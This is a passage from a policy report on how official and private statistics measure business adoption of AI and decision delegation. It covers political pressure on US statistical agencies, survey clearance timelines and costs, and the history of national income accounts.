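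A further directive requires agencies to announce in advance when they will publish the main economic indicators. A fixed calendar is a cheap and effective protection, because a minister can't quietly withhold a bad number if everyone knows when it is due. New BTOS results also come out on a regular schedule, every other Thursday at 10am. But agencies need funding to keep to a calendar. The government shutdown of autumn 2025 stopped BLS from collecting its household survey, so there is no official US unemployment rate for October 2025.

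The larger weakness is that OMB, which writes the directives and oversees compliance with them, is part of the Executive Office of the President. The directives were designed to restrain a department that pressures its statisticians. They offer much less protection when the pressure comes from the White House, as it did at least twice between August 2025 and October 2026.

### "Super Intelligence or SI"

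On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It requires all executive agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the order's definition of SI, which is whatever US law already defines as AI. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), the only consultation the order mentions was a poll of the president's social media followers, who preferred "super" to "superior".

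Twenty days later, the Census Bureau began using the new term in the BTOS. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) gives both wordings, which ask about use in the past two weeks and in any business function.

| | Before 19 October 2026 | From 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Artificial Intelligence (AI)" | "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" |
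| Examples | Machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents, voice recognition | Data analysis; generative SI for marketing, product design or coding; customer-service agents; forecasting or pricing; computer vision for quality control |

The bureau says it made the change because of the executive order. It does not suggest that respondents had trouble with the old name, and they probably did not. Most people in the field use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect far beyond any human's. A wholesaler could reasonably doubt that the term covers its stock-ordering software, though the words in brackets should make this clearer.

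The first results suggest that the new wording barely changed the headline figure. In the Census data tabulated in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, 24.6% of businesses reported using AI in the last survey with the old wording, followed by 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two. The initial drop of 0.4 points is well within the normal variation between surveys, since the figure fell by 1.4 points between two surveys in early 2026 for no obvious reason.

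Use was rising quickly, however, so a flat figure could hide a drop caused by the new wording. Each group of businesses answers every twelve weeks, so the figure from twelve weeks earlier is a better comparison than the one from the previous fortnight. Reported use rose by 2.4 and 2.6 points over twelve weeks in the two surveys with the new wording. In the six surveys before them, the twelve-week rise averaged 2.5 points and ranged from 1.8 to 3.2. The comparison is rough, partly because the bureau switched to a new sample in the summer, but it shows no visible effect from the new wording. By contrast, the broader question of November 2025 nearly doubled measured use.

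Estimates for small groups are harder to interpret. In health care and social assistance, reported use rose from 24.8% to 27.6% between two surveys, then fell to 24.6% in the next one, when the wording changed. Someone who wanted to show that the new name had ruined the survey could cite this drop, while someone who wanted to show the opposite could cite the national total.

IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9% of respondents answered "do not know", up from 10–11% in earlier surveys. Nobody has established that the renaming caused the rise. If it did, the additional "do not know" answers probably came from firms that would otherwise have said no, because the share saying yes continued on its earlier trend. That matters little for measuring adoption, but many respondents would have to guess at a question about delegation even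 without a new name.

Another problem, which more data won't fix, is that the new question changed the examples as well as the name. The new examples are better, since a shop manager is more likely to recognise "forecasting or pricing" than "natural language processing". They may have increased the yes answers while the new name reduced them. Sending each version to a random half of one panel, about 100,000 businesses each, would have separated the two effects.

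So the order took away the bureau's control over its question, although perhaps without much loss of accuracy. It could still make results hard to compare over time. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, compares two supplements, two years apart, in which the bureau asked how AI had affected a business's total employment. A decrease was reported by 2.6% of firms in the first and 2.0% in the second. The comparison works because the bureau asked the same question both times. A delegation series would need the same wording for a decade or more, and the current wording may not last a year. The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition of SI for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the one in the statute. A new legal definition could cause another series break, and this time the meaning would change as well as the name.

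The name has also become a sign of political loyalty. Trump has called people who still use the old term "the enemy", while California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using it. Giella reports that Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to ignore the new term too. Respondents to a voluntary survey now see the president's term, whether they like him or not. Even if respondents answer honestly, legislators who refuse to say "SI" may be slower to trust a chart that uses it.

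The bureau may not have had to comply so fully. Other agencies have been looser, such as the State Department, which calls its AI supply-chain initiative an effort on Super Intelligence but uses "AI" four times further down the page. Stanciuc notes that the order applies only as far as the law allows, and statistical law gives the bureau grounds to contest the order's application to its own questionnaires. But the bureau's leaders had to be willing to make that argument, and by then they had a recent example of what can happen to a statistician who displeases the president.

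### A commissioner dismissed over a revision

On 1 August 2025, BLS reported that the economy had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day, saying without offering evidence that the numbers were rigged. The Senate had confirmed her the year before for a four-year term, but this did not prevent the president from removing her.

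The accusation rested on a misunderstanding of how BLS produces the number. Many employers reply late to its monthly survey, so the bureau revises its estimates as their answers arrive. Career staff calculate the estimates, and the commissioner sees the result after they have finished. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same job in his first term, called the dismissal groundless.

If the firing was meant to produce better numbers, it failed. A month later BLS reported 22,000 new jobs for August and revised June to a loss of 13,000, the first monthly fall since 2020. Hundreds of people work on the jobs report, thousands of outsiders scrutinize it, and its methods are public, so a figure would be hard to falsify and even harder to keep hidden. The White House's first choice to replace McEntarfer, a think-tank economist who had attacked the bureau's work, withdrew within two months.

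A delegation statistic would be much more vulnerable than the jobs report because it doesn't exist yet. An agency head who wants to avoid controversy doesn't have to falsify it, and can instead decide that a question about whether AI makes decisions in American companies is premature, or that there is no room on the form. Outsiders couldn't tell that decision from an ordinary judgement about priorities. In August 2026 the Census Bureau had only an acting director, who is in a weak position to start an argument. The dismissal may therefore have done its greatest damage to statistics that were never started, but there is hardly any way to check because people won't notice that they are missing.

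### The ban on noise

On 4 June 2026 the Commerce Department intervened directly in statistical methods, issuing an order on how the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis may protect respondents' confidentiality. *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?*, by Jarosz, Lee and Dick, describes its effects. The order bans noise infusion, which statisticians had relied on to make small random changes to data so that nobody can work backwards from a table to a person or firm. The agencies are left mostly with coarsening (rounding, merging categories, giving ranges) and suppression (leaving cells blank).

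Suppose a survey found that four credit unions in Vermont let AI decide on loans. The bureau could add random noise and publish a figure close to four, but if it couldn't use noise, it would have to merge Vermont with its neighbours or publish nothing. Losing noise would hardly affect large national totals, and officials expect little disruption to the main economic indicators. It would mostly harm statistics on small groups, where one would expect delegation to show up first.

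Census officials defended the order at a statisticians' conference in August. They said that noise is hard to explain to the public, that the department wants to keep people's trust in federal statistics, and that the balance between detail, accuracy and confidentiality is a question of policy. In effect, they were offering to trade some independence for legitimacy. Their argument has some merit, because many demographers had complained for years about the noise in the 2020 census, and a hostile lobbyist can easily attack a figure that an agency has deliberately altered.

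At least three people in the audience answered that a department may decide to put accuracy first but should leave the choice of technique to the experts. The procedure was also poor, because the order needed no public comment as an internal directive and skipped the peer review that usually comes with a change of this size. Jarosz and colleagues add that leaked plans for the 2030 census use the order as a pretext for dropping questions on race, ethnicity and sexual orientation. The order has also led the bureau to indefinitely delay the 2025 results of the American Community Survey, its largest household survey.

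Officials said the order does not cover working papers or products that carry a disclaimer saying they don't represent the bureau's opinion. Bonney and colleagues reported the AI supplement in a paper of this kind. If the bureau ever asked about delegation, its economists might be able to publish more detail in a working paper than the bureau could in an official table. They would still have to protect respondents' confidentiality, but they would have more methods to choose from.

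### Britain and Canada

Other countries make this harder. In Britain, a 2007 law moved the Office for National Statistics from ministers' control to that of a board that answers to Parliament. A separate regulator decides whether a figure deserves the official label and publicly rebukes ministers who misuse figures. In 2017 the office stopped showing ministers its figures before publication.

This protection did not make the figures accurate. By October 2023, so few people were answering the British labour force survey that the Office for National Statistics suspended the results, and for a time the Bank of England set interest rates without a reliable unemployment rate. DSIT, whose job includes promoting AI, is a ministry, so the protection doesn't cover its question about checking AI's output.

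Canada strengthened its statistics law after a government overruled its statisticians. In 2010 ministers made the long census form voluntary, against professional advice, and the chief statistician, Munir Sheikh, resigned. The response rate fell from about 94% to under 70%. In 2017 Parliament gave the chief statistician authority over methods and a fixed term that a government cannot end at will. The cabinet can still direct the chief statistician on methods, but only openly, through a formal order. This would not stop a determined government, but it makes it harder for a general instruction to the civil service about which words to use to change a survey question as a side effect.

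### When the company owns the logs

AI companies have more control over their own figures than any president has over the BTOS. Anthropic decides what its Economic Index measures and when to publish it, can change how it classifies conversations, and has no legal duty to publish another edition.

It is less clear which way a company would want to bias the figure. Investors would take a high delegation figure as a sign that customers trust the product with important work, but regulators would take it as a sign that nobody is checking that work. A company preparing to sell shares would therefore want a higher figure than one facing a hearing in Congress, and the same company might be doing both. Readers can't simply correct for the bias, as they might with a tobacco firm's research on smoking.

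The clearest report of pressure concerns OpenAI. In December 2025 *Wired* reported that at least two members of the company's economic research team had left, and that people familiar with the matter thought the company had grown reluctant to publish work on AI's economic harms. Tom Cunningham, one of those who left, wrote in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. OpenAI rejected this account and pointed out that it had hired a chief economist and widened the scope of the team's work. In a memo to staff, its strategy chief argued that a company that releases AI should also build solutions to the problems it studies.

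The report alleges that OpenAI was selective about which findings it published. It relies largely on unnamed sources and one side of a disagreement, and it doesn't show that OpenAI falsified anything. But if a company publishes reassuring findings and holds back worrying ones, the overall picture can be wrong even when every published number is correct.

AI companies sometimes publish unflattering findings. Examples from Anthropic are the user ratings that Sharma and colleagues reported and the unread agent output that Wilmers and colleagues described. These findings are evidence of good faith, but only in the studies that Anthropic published.

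Interference with an official statistic is much easier to see than interference with a company's. Willison, who isn't a statistician, was updating an old chart of the BTOS figures when he couldn't find the question he remembered. He worked out what had happened from the bureau's website, which gives the new wording, the date of the change and the executive order behind it. When a company decides to drop a chart from a report, there is no such public record unless somebody resigns and talks. The American agencies may look worse than the AI companies partly because they have to work in public, where their mistakes are easier to see.

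### Card payments, universities and central banks

Some private indexes come from companies outside the AI industry. Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, measures the share of its business customers that pay for an AI product in a given month. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports a share of 55.9% for September 2026, from a sample of more than 85,000 businesses. Ramp has no AI model of its own to promote, and payment records are more reliable than executives' recollections. But the sample includes only Ramp's customers, so signing up a thousand software start-ups would raise the index even if no business in America had changed its behaviour.

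The figure already has some borrowed authority. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI in September, apparently based on Ramp's data. The Census Bureau put the share using AI at about 24%. Some of those businesses presumably use AI without paying for it, which makes the gap even harder to explain. A reader who sees the higher number on a Federal Reserve bank's website could easily mistake it for an official statistic.

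University and central-bank surveys have a better claim to independence. The executive survey by Yotzov and colleagues has thirteen authors from the Bank of England, the Bundesbank, the Atlanta Fed and several universities. Its funders are a British public research council, an American foundation and a programme at Stanford, so no single government or company could easily influence the results. But the same arrangement means that no institution officially endorses them. The paper carries the usual notice that its views belong to its authors and not to the banks, so a legislator can't quite cite it as the Bank of England's view on AI.

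Also, no one is required to keep such a survey going. A research council or foundation funds it for a few years and then moves on to something else, and a series on slow change is likely to look dull when the grant comes up for renewal. Some surveys do last. The University of Michigan has measured consumer sentiment since the 1940s, and when it moved from telephone to web interviews in 2024, it explained the change beforehand and published the effects. A private index can adopt most of the practices of a good statistical agency, including a release calendar and a public archive of its questions, but no one can require it to keep them.

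Funders who keep supporting a statistic can also distort it. The World Bank used to rank countries by how easy it was to do business in them. In 2021 outside investigators concluded that staff had improperly raised China's position in the 2018 edition, from 85th to 78th, under pressure from the bank's leaders, who were then negotiating with China and other member countries for more capital. Those leaders disputed the findings, and the bank abolished the ranking. An AI company that gave a university the money and the logs for a delegation index would be in a position rather like China's, since it would both fund the index and be measured by it.

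### What people say they trust

In the 2023 round of a regular British survey of public confidence in official statistics, nearly nine in ten of those with an opinion said they trusted the Office for National Statistics, and around seven in ten thought its figures were free from political interference. Yet its labour force survey became seriously unreliable that same year. Either the public had not noticed, or it was judging the office's honesty rather than its accuracy, which most people have no way to judge.

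Trust is lower in the United States, where polling for the American Statistical Association in 2025 found that only a little more than half of adults trusted federal statistics. That share fell by a few points between June and September. The dismissal at BLS happened during that period and may explain the drop, but so might several other events that summer.

These polls measure trust, which is easier to earn than legitimacy. People who say they trust the statistics office have usually lost nothing by trusting it. A harder test is whether a bank's lobbyist accepts a figure that is about to cost the bank money, which a poll of the public can't measure. He may accept it even if he doesn't trust the office, because he can't think of a better number or because he trusts the source of every alternative less.

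Official standing can also make a brief fluctuation seem more significant than it is. In September 2025 Apollo Global Management, an investment firm unrelated to Apollo Research, published a chart of the BTOS figures that appeared to show large companies using less AI, with the share falling from about 14% to 12% over the summer. By October 2026 it was about 41%. Part of that rise comes from the broader question introduced in November 2025, but the share also rose by about ten points between February and October with no change of wording. The earlier decline was probably noise, and a two-point dip in a charity's index would have attracted less attention, or at least more questions.

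### Numbers in law and numbers that only move markets

Some official figures take effect whether or not people trust them, because they have legal force. American law ties Social Security payments to a consumer price index, so pensioners who distrust the index still get the increase based on it. Legal force also makes a figure very hard to abandon. When the government shut down in October 2025, BLS postponed its other releases but called staff back to finish the September price figures, because nobody could calculate the next year's payments without them.

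A legislature could do something similar with delegation, for instance by requiring an inquiry once AI decides more than a given share of loan applications. This would protect the statistic from neglect, but it would also give lenders a reason to game it. A lender near the threshold could hire someone to click "approve" on every AI recommendation, which would reduce formal delegation to zero while leaving real authority with the AI. Price indices are harder to game this way because one shop can't move the national index by changing a label.

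Private numbers can be influential without legal force. The Institute for Supply Management, an American association of purchasing managers, asks its members each month whether their orders, output, staffing, deliveries and stocks have risen, fallen or stayed the same. For each item, the index is the share reporting a rise plus half the share reporting no change. If 30% report a rise, 50% no change and 20% a fall, the index is 30 + 25 = 55, and anything above 50 suggests growth. Traders react to the index within seconds, and central banks watch it closely.

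It kept that position despite an embarrassing mistake. On 2 June 2014 the institute published a headline figure of 53.2, raised it to 56.0 after outside economists queried it, and settled on 55.4 later that day. The institute had applied the wrong seasonal adjustment. Share prices dipped and recovered, and people kept using the index the following month.

Private AI figures already influence spending in a similar way, without needing official status. In *Every AI Adoption Number Is True*, Brown (2026) warns that a company will start spending to catch up if it sees a high adoption figure on a slide and decides it has fallen behind.

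But a private delegation index could not easily earn trust the way purchasing managers' indices did. The institute publishes its index on the first working day of the month, the Federal Reserve publishes its own estimate of industrial output a couple of weeks later, and anyone can compare the two. After several decades of these comparisons, people know roughly how far to trust the earlier figure. A private delegation index would have no official figure to be compared with. Its users could go ten years without learning whether it was any good, with only its makers' reputation to go on. Even a crude official question, asked every few years, would give them a way to check the private figures.

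## Speed and cost: how a new official question gets asked

The US Census Bureau took sixteen months to get its second set of AI questions from first public notice to published results. A research group could probably have done it in a few months. The bureau spent some of that time waiting for permission to test its questions, and another six weeks waiting for a government shutdown to end. In spring 2020, by contrast, it launched two new surveys about six weeks after the president declared a national emergency. Much of the delay comes from outside the agency, which matters to anyone deciding whom to lobby.

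### From proposal to publication

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995, a federal agency needs approval from OMB, the White House's budget office, before it asks ten or more people the same questions. The agency publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and takes comments for 60 days. It then sends its request to OMB and publishes another notice, which opens 30 more days of comments. OMB has up to 60 days to decide. Without delays between steps, clearance takes about four months.

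Before or during clearance, the agency does cognitive testing, in which interviewers ask a small number of people to answer a draft question and explain how they understood it. This takes weeks rather than months, but a proper test usually involves ten or more people, so it also needs OMB's approval. An agency can therefore be seeking approval to test a question and to use it at the same time.

The time needed to collect and publish answers depends on whether the question joins BTOS's core of standing questions or one of its supplements. Core results come out very fast. For the data that Willison charted, the bureau collected answers from 5 to 18 October 2026 and published them four days later. A supplement takes twelve weeks to collect, and the bureau has then needed one to two and a half months to process it.

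The full twelve weeks are worth waiting for because a single fortnight's sample could be too small. At the last supplement's response rate, the bureau gets about 19,500 replies a fortnight, roughly a quarter of them from businesses that use AI. If 2% of those businesses applied no human checking, as in the British government's survey, a fortnightly figure would be based on about a hundred firms.

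### The second AI supplement, step by step

| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| First comment period | 18 December 2024 to 18 February 2025 | 9 weeks |
| Revising the request | 18 February to 31 March 2025 | 6 weeks |
| Second comment period and OMB's review | 31 March to 29 May 2025 | 8 weeks |
| Testing, final wording and the shutdown | 29 May to 17 November 2025 | 25 weeks |
| Collection | 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026 | 12 weeks |
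| Processing and release | 8 February to 23 April 2026 | 11 weeks |

The last date needs explaining because the bureau announced the data twice. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Tip Sheet Number 9* (2026), dated 1 May, lists 23 April as the release date for the AI results. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026) presents them again on 7 May, alongside one of the survey's fortnightly updates.

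The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Supporting Statement A* (2025) reports that nobody commented on the first notice about renewing the survey for three years. The survey is the main official source on business use of AI, and a single letter about delegation would have been the only public comment. The bureau also discussed the new questions in December 2024 with the Federal Economic Statistics Advisory Committee, a panel of outside economists, but the Commerce Department abolished the committee less than three months later.

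Then the testing stalled. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2025) shows that at the end of March 2025 the bureau was still waiting for OMB to lift a hold on its cognitive-testing package. The bureau asked for approval anyway and attached questions it described as "proposed but untested". OMB agreed on 29 May, on condition that the bureau send the final wording later. The bureau's *Non-Substantive Change Request* (2025) reports that two rounds of tests ended on 20 June, and the bureau had its final questions by July.

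That arrangement saved time, because a "non-substantive change" doesn't need another round of public comment. It also meant that outsiders could comment only on a draft, so anyone who wanted a delegation question had to propose it before the tests, when the bureau was still choosing its topics.

The bureau had planned to start collecting answers on 6 October 2025, but the shutdown began five days before that, and collection started six weeks late. Without that delay, the supplement would have taken just under fifteen months, or between thirteen and fourteen if the bureau had also processed the answers as quickly as it did the first time. That seems a fair estimate for a delegation question without unusual delays, though such a question might need more testing than most because many respondents would have to guess the answer.

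### Faster and slower cases

The first AI supplement was faster, taking between eight and nine months from filing to publication. The bureau filed its *Proposed Supplement Questions* around July 2023 and began collecting on 4 December. It published the results on 28 March 2024, as announced in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data* (2024). This comparison somewhat understates the time the first supplement took, because staff must have worked on the questions before filing them. Even so, it is odd that the repeat took longer when it reused most of the questions.

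The pandemic surveys were much faster. The weekly Small Business Pulse Survey began in April 2020, according to slides from FDLP (2024), the government's programme for supplying documents to libraries. Its household counterpart began the same month. Ron Jarmin, a long-serving Census Bureau official, calls the Pulse surveys "very nimble" in his slides, *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics*. Their content rotated, so staff could swap questions as the crisis changed. The small-business survey later became BTOS.

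OMB made this possible by using its emergency procedure, which lets an agency skip the usual comment periods for up to 180 days if waiting would cause public harm. A delegation question seems unlikely to qualify. The procedure needs a moment of crisis, and people want this statistic because they fear a change that has no obvious one.

The Annual Business Survey, which covers research, innovation and emerging technologies, is one of the slower routes for a new question. The Census Project's *Follow-up Comments Requested on Revising the Annual Business Survey* (2026) describes a revision whose comment periods ran from autumn 2025 to 6 March 2026. The revision folded a separate survey of research spending into it, so the bureau and its partner agency had to agree on new questions and test them. Publication is slower still. The bureau expected to release the survey's results for 2022 in autumn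 2024, nearly two years after that year ended.

The EU's yearly survey of technology use in businesses falls somewhere in between. The European Commission usually sets the questions by regulation in the summer before the survey, and Eurostat publishes the results about a year and a half later, in the winter after the survey. Its advantage over any American supplement is that countries across the EU ask nearly the same questions at the same time.

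Several things separate the fast cases from the slow ones, though the difficulty of the subject isn't obviously one of them. BTOS respondents tick boxes online and seldom need to look anything up, whereas respondents to a survey about research spending have to check their accounts. The bureau also releases BTOS results as "experimental" data, so it can publish before it has years of experience with a question. And BTOS already has a place for new topics, so someone proposing a topic doesn't have to persuade anyone to start a new survey.

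But there has been only one such place a year. The bureau gave it to AI in 2023–24, to working from home in 2024–25 and to AI again in 2025–26. A delegation question that just missed the first AI supplement would have waited almost two years for the next. This wait could easily be longer than all the clearance steps combined, and a lobbyist can shorten it by finding out early when the bureau will choose its next topic.

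A research group can decide to ask a question without waiting in such a queue, and this is where it saves the most time. It may also publish sooner after collecting the data, but that difference is modest. The executive survey by Yotzov and colleagues was in the field at almost the same time as the Census Bureau's second supplement, and the researchers published in February, about two months before the bureau. Anthropic reported early findings from its user survey about two months after launching it.

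It can also revise its questions, which may matter more than the months saved, because the first wording for a concept as unsettled as delegation will probably be wrong. A group that discovers its respondents have misread "without approval" can fix the wording for the next round. The bureau can make small repairs, but any substantive change requires another request to OMB and another 30 days of comments.

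### What people are already asking for

Lobbying for federal data on AI is plentiful, but nearly all of it is about jobs and use. In September 2025, a group of economists wrote a letter calling for better data. Appropriators added language on the subject to spending legislation for 2026, and nine senators sent their own letter in March 2026. Senators Jim Banks and John Hickenlooper have a bill on preparing the workforce for AI. Senators Mark Warner and Ted Budd introduced another in May 2026, which would have the Labor Department publish "aggregated workforce transparency data", according to FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026). Any of these bills that hasn't passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

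Senators naturally focus on jobs because their voters worry about losing them. If a lender lets AI decide its loans without dismissing anyone, senators have no job losses to complain about. The think tanks are closer to the technical detail but are concerned with other gaps in the statistics. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* asked the Census Bureau to cover AI investment in a different survey. It also praised BTOS for having asked its AI questions in July 2025, four months before businesses first saw them, an error that shows even people who follow these surveys closely can lose track of the timetable.

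The official item that came closest to delegation was a checkbox for "Decision management systems", one of eighteen technologies and applications that the U.S. Census Bureau listed in its proposed questions for the first AI supplement. These programs apply rules or models to routine cases, such as whether to refund a customer. A tick would have shown that a firm had such a system, but not whether staff checked its decisions. For the second supplement, the bureau replaced the question containing this list with two others, one on AI techniques and one on business functions, to clarify the concepts and improve the answers.

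Supporters of better data have also proposed AI questions for two household surveys. One is the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey used to calculate the unemployment rate. Unlike a business survey, it could reach the loan officer herself, which is an advantage for measuring delegation. She knows whether she reads the files, and she may be more willing to admit at home that she doesn't than her employer would be on a company form. But one member of a household often answers for the others, and her husband is unlikely to know whether she reads the files.

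The other is NLSY27, a new group of teenagers whom BLS plans to follow into adult life. BLS is still interviewing people from the group it recruited in 1979, so NLSY27 may be the only survey in which researchers could ask the same people about delegation for forty years. In the first ten years, few of them will have jobs that involve decisions like approving loans.

BLS is furthest along with a set of AI questions for the American Time Use Survey, in which people report how they spent a full day. It published the first notice on 10 July 2026 and took comments until 8 September (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). If OMB approves, collection should start in January 2027 and last two years. BLS usually publishes each year's results the following summer, so the first full-year results would arrive around mid-2028, two years after the notice.

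The questions cover whether people use AI tools, what for, and how use relates to time spent on work, household activities, education and leisure. The answers would help fill the gap in official data on households. But a diary records what a person did, and complete delegation may leave nothing to record. Someone who uses a chatbot for twenty minutes to compare insurance policies will report it, but if her AI agent renews the policy overnight without asking her, she has no activity to write down. People's recorded time with AI could therefore fall as they delegate more.

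### The notice of September 2026

On 9 September 2026 the Census Bureau proposed making AI a larger and more permanent part of BTOS. Census State Data Centers (2026) circulated the notice, Federal Register document 2026-18304, the same day, and Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026) summarises it. The bureau wants to run the AI supplement again with minor changes and move three AI questions into the core. They ask whether a business uses generative AI, how AI has affected its total number of employees, and, in a new question, how AI has affected new employees. Only businesses that say they use AI would see these questions.

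None of the three questions is about who decides, but their history gives some idea of how long a question takes to become permanent. The U.S. Census Bureau first asked about AI's effect on total employment in December 2023 and proposed that question for the core 33 months later. It first asked employers about their workers' use of generative AI in November 2025 and proposed a question on generative AI for the core within ten months. Demand probably explains the difference. In its 2025 filing, the bureau called AI content one of the most requested parts of BTOS, with strong interest from agencies, researchers and the national media.

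The bureau says in the notice that it is looking at other AI topics for future versions of BTOS and is considering whether to publish supplement data more often than once a year. This may be the most useful part of the notice for anyone lobbying for a question on delegation. It means the bureau is open to suggestions, at least officially, and a more frequent supplement would shorten the wait for a new question.

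The 30-day comment period closed in early October, and it is unclear whether OMB has approved the changes. The form in use from 19 October already had new wording, but that came from the president's order on "Super Intelligence", which took only twenty days to reach the questionnaire. If the White House wanted a delegation question, the normal timetable apparently would not delay it much.

A request from inside the government can also help, even if it doesn't come from the president. In its 2025 filing, the U.S. Census Bureau proposed a new core question on extreme weather because the Small Business Administration had asked for it. A delegation question would benefit from a similar request from another agency. This could plausibly come from a banking regulator that wanted to know how many lenders let software make decisions, and it might be more persuasive than a request from people worried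 about human extinction.

### What a question costs

The bureau estimated that BTOS costs the government about $2.23 million a year, which it pays from its own budget. It expected 636,000 completed forms a year, or about $3.50 per form. If the response rate all year matched that of the second AI supplement, each form would cost about $4.80. Both figures are low for a business survey because the bureau already has the business register and sends most of its invitations by email.

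The BTOS budget doesn't give a separate price for a supplement. The supplement accounts for a fifth of the time the bureau expects respondents to spend, so a proportional share of the budget would be about $450,000. The extra cost is probably lower, since the survey would be running anyway, but the budget may not include pay for the economists who write the questions and analyse the answers.

Respondents bear more of the cost than the government does. The bureau allows ten minutes for the core questions and ten for a supplement, which adds up to 132,500 hours a year. At an accountant's average wage of $41.70 an hour, that comes to $5.5 million, including $1.1 million for the supplement. These figures are upper limits, since the average business finishes the core in under six minutes and many skip most of the AI questions because they don't use AI.

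By the same arithmetic, a delegation question that took half a minute would cost respondents about $55,000 in time if everyone answered it, or around $14,000 if only AI users did. These sums are small, so the added length is a stronger objection to a single question than the money. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Welcome to the Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2024), a draft of the second AI questionnaire, would have taken a business 25 minutes, and the bureau cut the final version to 20. It also considered a question about specific applications of AI but left it out to reduce the burden on respondents. A delegation question would have to be more useful than whatever it displaced, and the bureau has reason to be strict about what it includes because the survey is voluntary and has a 10% response rate.

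Outside organisations can sometimes help pay for new questions. The Census Bureau runs the Annual Business Survey with the National Science Foundation's statistics centre, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation sponsors a regular supplement to the Current Population Survey on who has a bank account. Such a supplement costs more than adding a few questions to BTOS. In the mid-2010s BLS asked Congress for about $1.6 million a year to add one to the Current Population Survey. American law also lets the Commerce Department undertake joint projects with charities, universities and other non-profit or research organisations if the parties share the costs fairly.

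The Management and Organizational Practices Survey, which Jarmin lists among the Census surveys with AI content, already asks manufacturers whether the plant or its headquarters decides on hiring and pay rises. Economists from several universities helped design it, with money from the National Science Foundation. Adding software as a possible answer would be a much smaller step than writing a delegation question from scratch. The survey covers only manufacturing and runs every few years, so it would give poor early warning, but it would be a good place to find out whether managers can answer such a question.

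The cost of a private panel is harder to estimate, because the people who run them rarely publish their budgets. Yotzov and colleagues name their funders but not the amounts. If a research firm charged $100 for each completed interview with a senior manager, which is a guess, a panel of 5,000 firms answering four times a year would cost $2 million. That is almost as much as the whole of BTOS, for about a twenty-fifth as many responses. A single survey of 3,500 firms would cost $350,000. The private panel would still be better value for some purposes, because its interviews reach someone who may know the answer, whereas BTOS gets a few ticked boxes, at $4.80 a response, from whoever opened the email.

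Lobbying to add one question to BTOS would cost $225,000 if it took eighteen months of work by an analyst who cost $150,000 a year. If one such campaign in five succeeded, which is also a guess, each success would cost about $1.1 million, a little over half the cost of the private panel for one year. The Census Bureau would then pay to keep asking the question for as long as it stayed on the form.

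## Unofficial indicators that became official, and some that did not

Nobody knows how often campaigns for new official statistics succeed, because most failures go unrecorded. But several well-known American statistics began outside government, and their histories give some idea of how long adoption takes and whose support it needs. The government later dropped two of them, which matters to anyone who wants a series to run for decades.

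### National income

In 1915 Scott Nearing, a socialist, published a book arguing that property owners took far too much of the national income and left workers only about half. Nahum Stone, who shared Nearing's politics, reviewed the book and thought it had missed several kinds of work, such as farm labour. He put the workers' share nearer 70%. *Off to a Good Start* (Rockoff, 2020) describes how the review impressed Malcolm Rorty, a conservative business economist, who invited Stone to lunch. Together they proposed an organisation to produce figures that people of any politics could accept. It opened in 1920 as the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER).

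Foundations paid for the NBER's early work on national income, first the Commonwealth Fund and then Carnegie and Rockefeller charities. In 1921 the NBER published estimates for 1909 to 1919. One economist added up what people paid for final products, and another what people earned by producing them. Every payment is somebody's income, so the totals should have matched, and they came out close. A delegation index could try a similar check by asking both lenders and the companies that sell them software how many loans the software decided.

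The government became interested during the Depression. In June 1932 the Senate passed a resolution from Robert La Follette Jr. requiring the Commerce Department to estimate national income for 1929 to 1931. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020), La Follette wanted more federal spending and needed better information on where to direct it. The department borrowed Simon Kuznets from the NBER to lead the study. His team compiled the estimates from theses, scattered reports and a few quick surveys of their own. The Department of Commerce's *National Income, 1929-32* (1934) reached the Senate on 4 January 1934. It estimated that national income had fallen by about half over those years, and President Roosevelt cited the figures when he proposed his recovery programme.

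The definition of national income changed after the government took over the estimates. Kuznets wanted to measure what reached consumers, so in peacetime he would have left out most military spending, which he saw as a cost of staying safe. After the Second World War, the Commerce Department counted it. Rockoff thinks this was partly because the people who used the department's figures wanted to manage total spending and employment. Unpaid housework stayed out, although Kuznets valued it at more than a quarter of national income in 1929.

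Income distribution, the question Stone and Rorty had started with, also lost its central place. When Rockoff wrote in 2020, the Commerce Department was only preparing to publish income by class alongside the total. People who worry about lost human influence could likewise see an agency adopt their survey but leave out the part they cared about.

The NBER continued its own series after the government took over. In *National Income, 1919-1935*, Kuznets (1937) revised the official figures to make them comparable with earlier years. Someone will probably have to do the same for any delegation statistic that moves from a university to an agency, since the agency is unlikely to keep the university's wording.

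### Crime reports

Congress asked for national crime statistics in 1870, and a police association resolved to collect them in 1871, but nobody managed to for almost sixty years. Each state had its own criminal code, and there was no agreed way to add up offences across states.

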